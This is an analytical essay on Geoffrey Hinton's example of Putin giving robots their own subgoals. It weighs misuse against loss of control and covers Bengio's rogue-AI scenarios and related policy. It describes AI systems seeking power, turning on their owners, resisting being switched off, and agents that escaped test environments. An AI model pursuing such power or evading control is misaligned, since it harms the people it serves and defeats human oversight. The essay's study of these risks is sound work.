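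The convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. The talks collapsed shortly before 5 am on 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Before the conference, Bot Mutiny had reported that the United States was also trying to block binding rules.

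Hinton had met such reluctance about ten years before the podcast, when he and others wrote to Britain's defence ministry to urge regulation of these weapons. As he remembered it, the ministry replied that they were too far off to regulate, and ended by suggesting that they might be too useful. He now sees no way to stop their development. His one hope is that governments will agree to a ban after seeing the weapons used, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War, and he pointed out that nobody was using those in Ukraine. He was too optimistic about that, since in May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops.

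## Is the example about misuse or loss of control?

Hinton's example packs four claims into a couple of sentences. Written out as an argument, they are:

1. Some bad actor will have capable AI.
2. That actor will let the AI set its own subgoals.
3. Getting more power will be among those subgoals.
4. The AI will then pursue power against everyone, including its owner.

The first two steps concern misuse because they describe what a person does, while the other two concern loss of control because they describe what the machine does once it can set its own subgoals. The word "will" is stronger than anything Hinton told the BBC, but using it makes it easier to see where the argument could fail.

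The last step, from seeking power to turning on Putin, needs the most support, and Hinton's quoted words don't cover it. "I need to get more power" doesn't specify who benefits. A robot that captures a power station for the Russian army has gained power in a way Putin would welcome. The robot would turn on him only if it put its original goal above his later orders. Putin would then be an obstacle, because he could switch it off or give it something else to do. A robot whose only goal was to do whatever Putin currently wanted would have good reason to gather power for him and little reason to keep it from him. But nobody knows how to build such a robot reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend, is still "an open scientific problem".

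A robot that turned on its owner might also lose, because other people would have capable AI by then and could use it to defend themselves. Hinton partly agrees. According to *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he thinks only other advanced AI systems could keep a rogue one under control. That defence works only if the other systems don't turn on people too, so it requires at least partly solving the same problem.

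### Changing the owner, then the robots

Suppose a relief agency, rather than Putin, gives its robots this freedom to deliver food in a famine. Control over roads, fuel and warehouses would help them do it. Whether they would seek that control, and whether they would resist if the agency tried to stop them, depends on their goals, their training and how well people monitor them. The agency's good intentions don't settle either question. Whether Hinton's reasoning about power is sound doesn't depend on Putin's character, and if it is sound, it applies to the agency's robots too.

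The owner does affect how much damage the robots could do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of an AI system's surroundings that matter for loss of control: how critical the systems around it are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. Putin's robots would have weapons and permission to kill, whereas the agency's robots would have lorries. A reckless owner is also more likely to skip precautions.

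To illustrate how much a bad actor might change the overall risk, suppose ten owners run powerful AI systems. Nine are careful and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing control, while the tenth is reckless and has a 10 per cent chance. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one owner loses control is 1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.9, or about 18 per cent. Replacing the reckless owner with a careful one lowers this to just under 10 per cent, but with a hundred careful owners it would be about 63 per cent. Removing the bad actor can therefore nearly halve the risk, but adding enough well-meaning owners can raise it above its original level.

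The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that as people grow more attached to AI systems, some may want to remove the systems' restrictions for ethical reasons. An owner who did this would take the second step of Hinton's argument without being a bad actor.

Suppose instead that Putin still gave the orders but the robots were perfectly obedient. They would do what he said, stop when he told them to and seek nothing for themselves. Ukrainians would be no safer, because the robots would still kill people and would obey orders that some human soldiers would refuse. The robots might form subgoals such as crossing a river, but Putin would still be misusing them even though they no longer had the subgoal of getting power for themselves.

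Obedience could make the misuse worse, because a ruler with an obedient robot army needs the cooperation of fewer people. Hinton told Zhao that a government in control of AI, whether in the United States or China, finds it very easy to suppress dissent. The AI in that case does exactly what its owner wants. Research that makes AI more obedient would therefore reduce the danger of losing control but give Putin a better weapon. Hinton recognised this difficulty at EmTech Digital. Brown quotes him as wanting a way to make sure machines smarter than us still do things that benefit us, in a world with "bad actors who want to build robot soldiers that kill people".

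### Hinton's own answer

At the same conference, someone asked Hinton whether we would be safe if there were no bad actors. He replied "I don't know", then said we would be safer. The examples of the relief agency and the obedient army also suggest that bad actors add to the danger, but that removing them might not be enough.

In June 2023, Hinton listed existential risk separately among the ways AI might harm people. CTV News' *'Godfather of AI' shares 6 ways the tech might harm humans* quotes him saying that AI will be able to work out that it is "good to get control so you can achieve other goals", an explanation that doesn't depend on a bad actor.

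Hinton mentioned Putin again in an interview with the Atlantic on 24 September 2026. According to Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton said that an AI might derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people "even if it's not a bad actor" who gave it the original goal. Putin's part is smaller than in the BBC's 2023 version, where he gives robots the ability to create subgoals. In Ma's summary, he is someone who could give an AI a nefarious goal, and the AI derives the subgoals whoever owns it. This fits what happened between the two interviews, since AI agents now routinely set subgoals.

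Hinton's example in the Atlantic interview involves no malicious person. He imagined giving an AI the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could have a better world to live in, and probably did not intend for it to get rid of them.

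This example removes the bad actor, but it also changes the mechanism. Getting rid of people would cut emissions directly, whereas power is useful for almost any task. The example is also partly reassuring, because the smarter system understands the request better. Hinton was not much reassured, since a system can understand what people want without caring about it. He said that present systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal people give them. He added that a system much smarter than us would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done", so the power-seeking subgoal in the BBC example can arise without a bad actor.

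*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), by contrast, treats it as uncertain whether a superintelligent AI's goals would clash with human ones. It also points out that the reasons for expecting advanced AI to seek power resemble neorealism, a theory of international relations. Neorealists argue that states seek power or security because no higher authority protects them, whatever their leaders are like. If the resemblance holds, Putin's character does little to explain what Russia does, and even less to explain what his robots would do.

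### One danger or two?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote with Yoshua Bengio as chair, treats misuse and loss of control separately. Its section on malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control comes under malfunctions, along with failures such as invented facts and faulty code. The report uses the term only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so robots that the Russian army could round up in a week would not qualify.

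The two categories overlap where somebody designs or instructs an AI to undermine human control. But Hinton's Putin presumably wants to stay in charge and loses control by mistake, so his robots fit better under misalignment, where a system's behaviour conflicts with what people intended. On this classification, the example describes a malfunction in a bad actor's weapon. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly puts Hinton's example under rogue AIs, although its chapter on malicious use covers people who deliberately release uncontrolled agents.

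The classification matters because there is much more evidence of misuse than of loss of control. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on incident records up to the end of August 2026, finds that misuse is among the risks already more pronounced in actual incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control in the strict sense. Its evidence predates December 2025, so it doesn't cover the agents that escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026, though those incidents also fall well short of a permanent loss of control. The evidence of misuse, though plentiful, doesn't show that AI will seize power, so anyone who uses the Putin example to argue that it will needs separate evidence.

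Bengio connected misuse and loss of control in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published in May 2023, the same month as Hinton's BBC interview. He thanked Hinton for comments on a draft. He defined a rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He argued that the fastest route to one is for a genocidal person with the right skills to build it on purpose. He also described how one could arise unintentionally, when a military organisation gives AI agents more autonomy to help it in a cyberwar, or a company does so to win customers. A subgoal could then lead to great harm.

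One of Bengio's cases closely resembles Hinton's. A military AI is assigned to destroy an enemy's computer infrastructure. It works out that it needs more experience and data, comes to see the enemy's people as obstacles, and acts in ways its owners never intended. Bengio also imagined people asking an AI to fix climate change and the AI designing a virus to kill much of the population. Hinton's carbon dioxide illustration, three years later, is nearly the same.

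But Bengio describes alternative routes to harm, so each new route adds to the total risk, while Hinton's example requires all four of its steps to happen. If each step had an even chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four happening would be one in 16. Showing that Putin would never free his robots would refute the example, but genocidal people could still misuse AI and well-meaning companies could still lose control of it.

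Bengio also observed that the way a misaligned system becomes harmful is "not as known, simple and clear" as the way people become bad actors, which suggests why a bad actor is useful in an explanation. People already understand why Putin might want a robot army, so the example makes it easier to explain how a misaligned system could become harmful. But they may remember only the part about Putin, which is all that some of the press coverage covered.

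### Who has argued from it

Nearly all the sources that use the example are press reports. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* seems to be the only research paper that uses it and names Putin, and no law or government strategy appears to quote the example.

British politicians quickly took up Hinton's warnings, but not the Putin example. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records a question of 9 May asking how the government assessed concerns expressed by Hinton and other technology workers. The minister, Viscount Camrose, pointed in reply to a white paper published in March, before Hinton left Google. Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reproduces a House of Lords debate from that July, in which Viscount Chandos quoted Hinton's remark that humanity may be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence" and mentioned bad actors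 as a separate danger.

*Ethical Considerations in Human-Centered AI*, a medical paper about chatbots for cancer care, also includes Hinton's two ideas. It discusses misuse by malicious actors in elections or warfare and then AI's capacity to create subgoals, without naming Putin or explaining how one leads to the other.

### What policies would follow

Few people argue explicitly from the example, so its influence on policy is hard to trace. It could still seem to support several policies, some of them much better than others.

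Limits on releasing model weights might keep capable AI away from the bad actor. A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the models where nobody is monitoring them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends restricting access to the most dangerous models and holding developers legally liable for damage. Such limits would probably achieve less against Putin than against a small group with neither spies nor data centres. Russia does build on models that others have released, but Qwen and DeepSeek are Chinese, so American or European rules would not cover them. A large state can also try to steal weights or train its own models.

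Export controls on advanced chips could delay a rival's hyper-intelligent robots, but they would do less to stop the simpler weapons Russia already has, which need little computing power. Neither chip controls nor limits on model weights would help if a company in the exporting country lost control of its own system.

When Hinton told the BBC that "China would just get a big lead" if everybody in the United States stopped developing AI, he was explaining why a pause would be difficult, not arguing for staying ahead of rivals. He also opposed stopping because he expected more benefits than risks in the shorter term. A technological lead could help a country defend itself against Putin's robots, but it wouldn't prevent him from building them, and a government that cut corners to keep its lead might be the first to lose control. On a Lawfare podcast in June 2026, Robert Wright called the race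 towards superintelligence dangerously destabilising. In CFR's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, Sebastian Mallaby argues that even within American policy, staying ahead of China conflicts with calming an anxious public and keeping innovation alive.

The Putin example is a weak argument for rules that bind every developer, because a ruler who invades his neighbours is unlikely to follow safety regulations carefully. The relief agency's robots are a better example, since their owner would probably follow the rules and might need them. Hinton told the BBC that he was an expert on the science, not on policy, but that governments had to make sure developers thought hard about how to keep AI from "going rogue". By September 2026 he had a more definite proposal. Ma reports that he wanted the government to have independent evaluators test models, and that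 lawmakers had responded well to a comparison with how the FDA, the American medicines regulator, ensures that drugs are safe. He thought the leading companies' calls to slow down were better than nothing but not enough. American evaluators could not inspect a Russian military laboratory, but they might find a dangerous tendency in an American model before its release, while the model can still be kept from everyone, including Putin.

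The last step of the argument supports cooperation with rival governments well, though this is the least obvious policy to draw from an example with Putin as the villain. If the robots would turn on their owner, Putin has a selfish reason not to give them their own subgoals. Brown reports that at EmTech, Hinton thought competition between countries like the United States and China made it inevitable that somebody would develop the technology. He still hoped countries would cooperate against a takeover, because "we're all in the same boat with respect to the existential threat". Bengio similarly argued that the United States, China and Russia could agree on a treaty because a rogue AI would endanger people of every nationality. He compared this to the fear of nuclear war that probably led Washington and Moscow to negotiate over their arsenals.

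Hinton later told Zhao that he expects governments to cooperate on preventing an AI takeover, where their interests coincide, but not on cyberattacks, fake videos or autonomous weapons, where their interests conflict. He suggested that each country set up a research institute with access to its most advanced AI. The institutes could share methods for making AI not want to take control without revealing how their best systems work. Russia's obstruction of the weapons talks in Geneva fits his prediction about autonomous weapons. Cooperation on preventing a takeover depends on governments believing that their own AI might turn on them, so a ruler who expects obedient robots has little reason to sign an agreement.

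### A foreign villain

Because the example names Putin, British or American readers may wrongly conclude that the danger lies in Russia and that their own companies and armed forces can safely give AI as much freedom as they like. The BBC version encourages this mistake more than the one Hinton gave MIT Technology Review, which also named Ron DeSantis as a bad actor. Naming Putin also makes an arms race look sensible, since the natural response to an enemy with a dangerous weapon is to build a better one.

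Hinton has also criticized Americans. He told Zhao that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were behaving irresponsibly, and that China's leaders were more likely than Donald Trump to understand the existential threat because many of them are engineers. In an October 2026 interview, which Common Dreams covered in *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* (2026), he attacked Trump's understanding of AI. These remarks answer the charge that he sees danger only abroad. They do less to correct the impression the example gives, because most people who come across it won't have read his other interviews, and a list of irresponsible Americans still suggests that AI would be safe if more responsible people controlled it.

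In November 2026, Hinton told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that people are creating "alien beings" that could threaten mankind. This image isn't tied to any country, so nobody hearing it would think that only Russia had a problem. But it includes no owner of the machines, so it can't explain, as the Putin example does, why somebody would give a dangerous machine its own subgoals.
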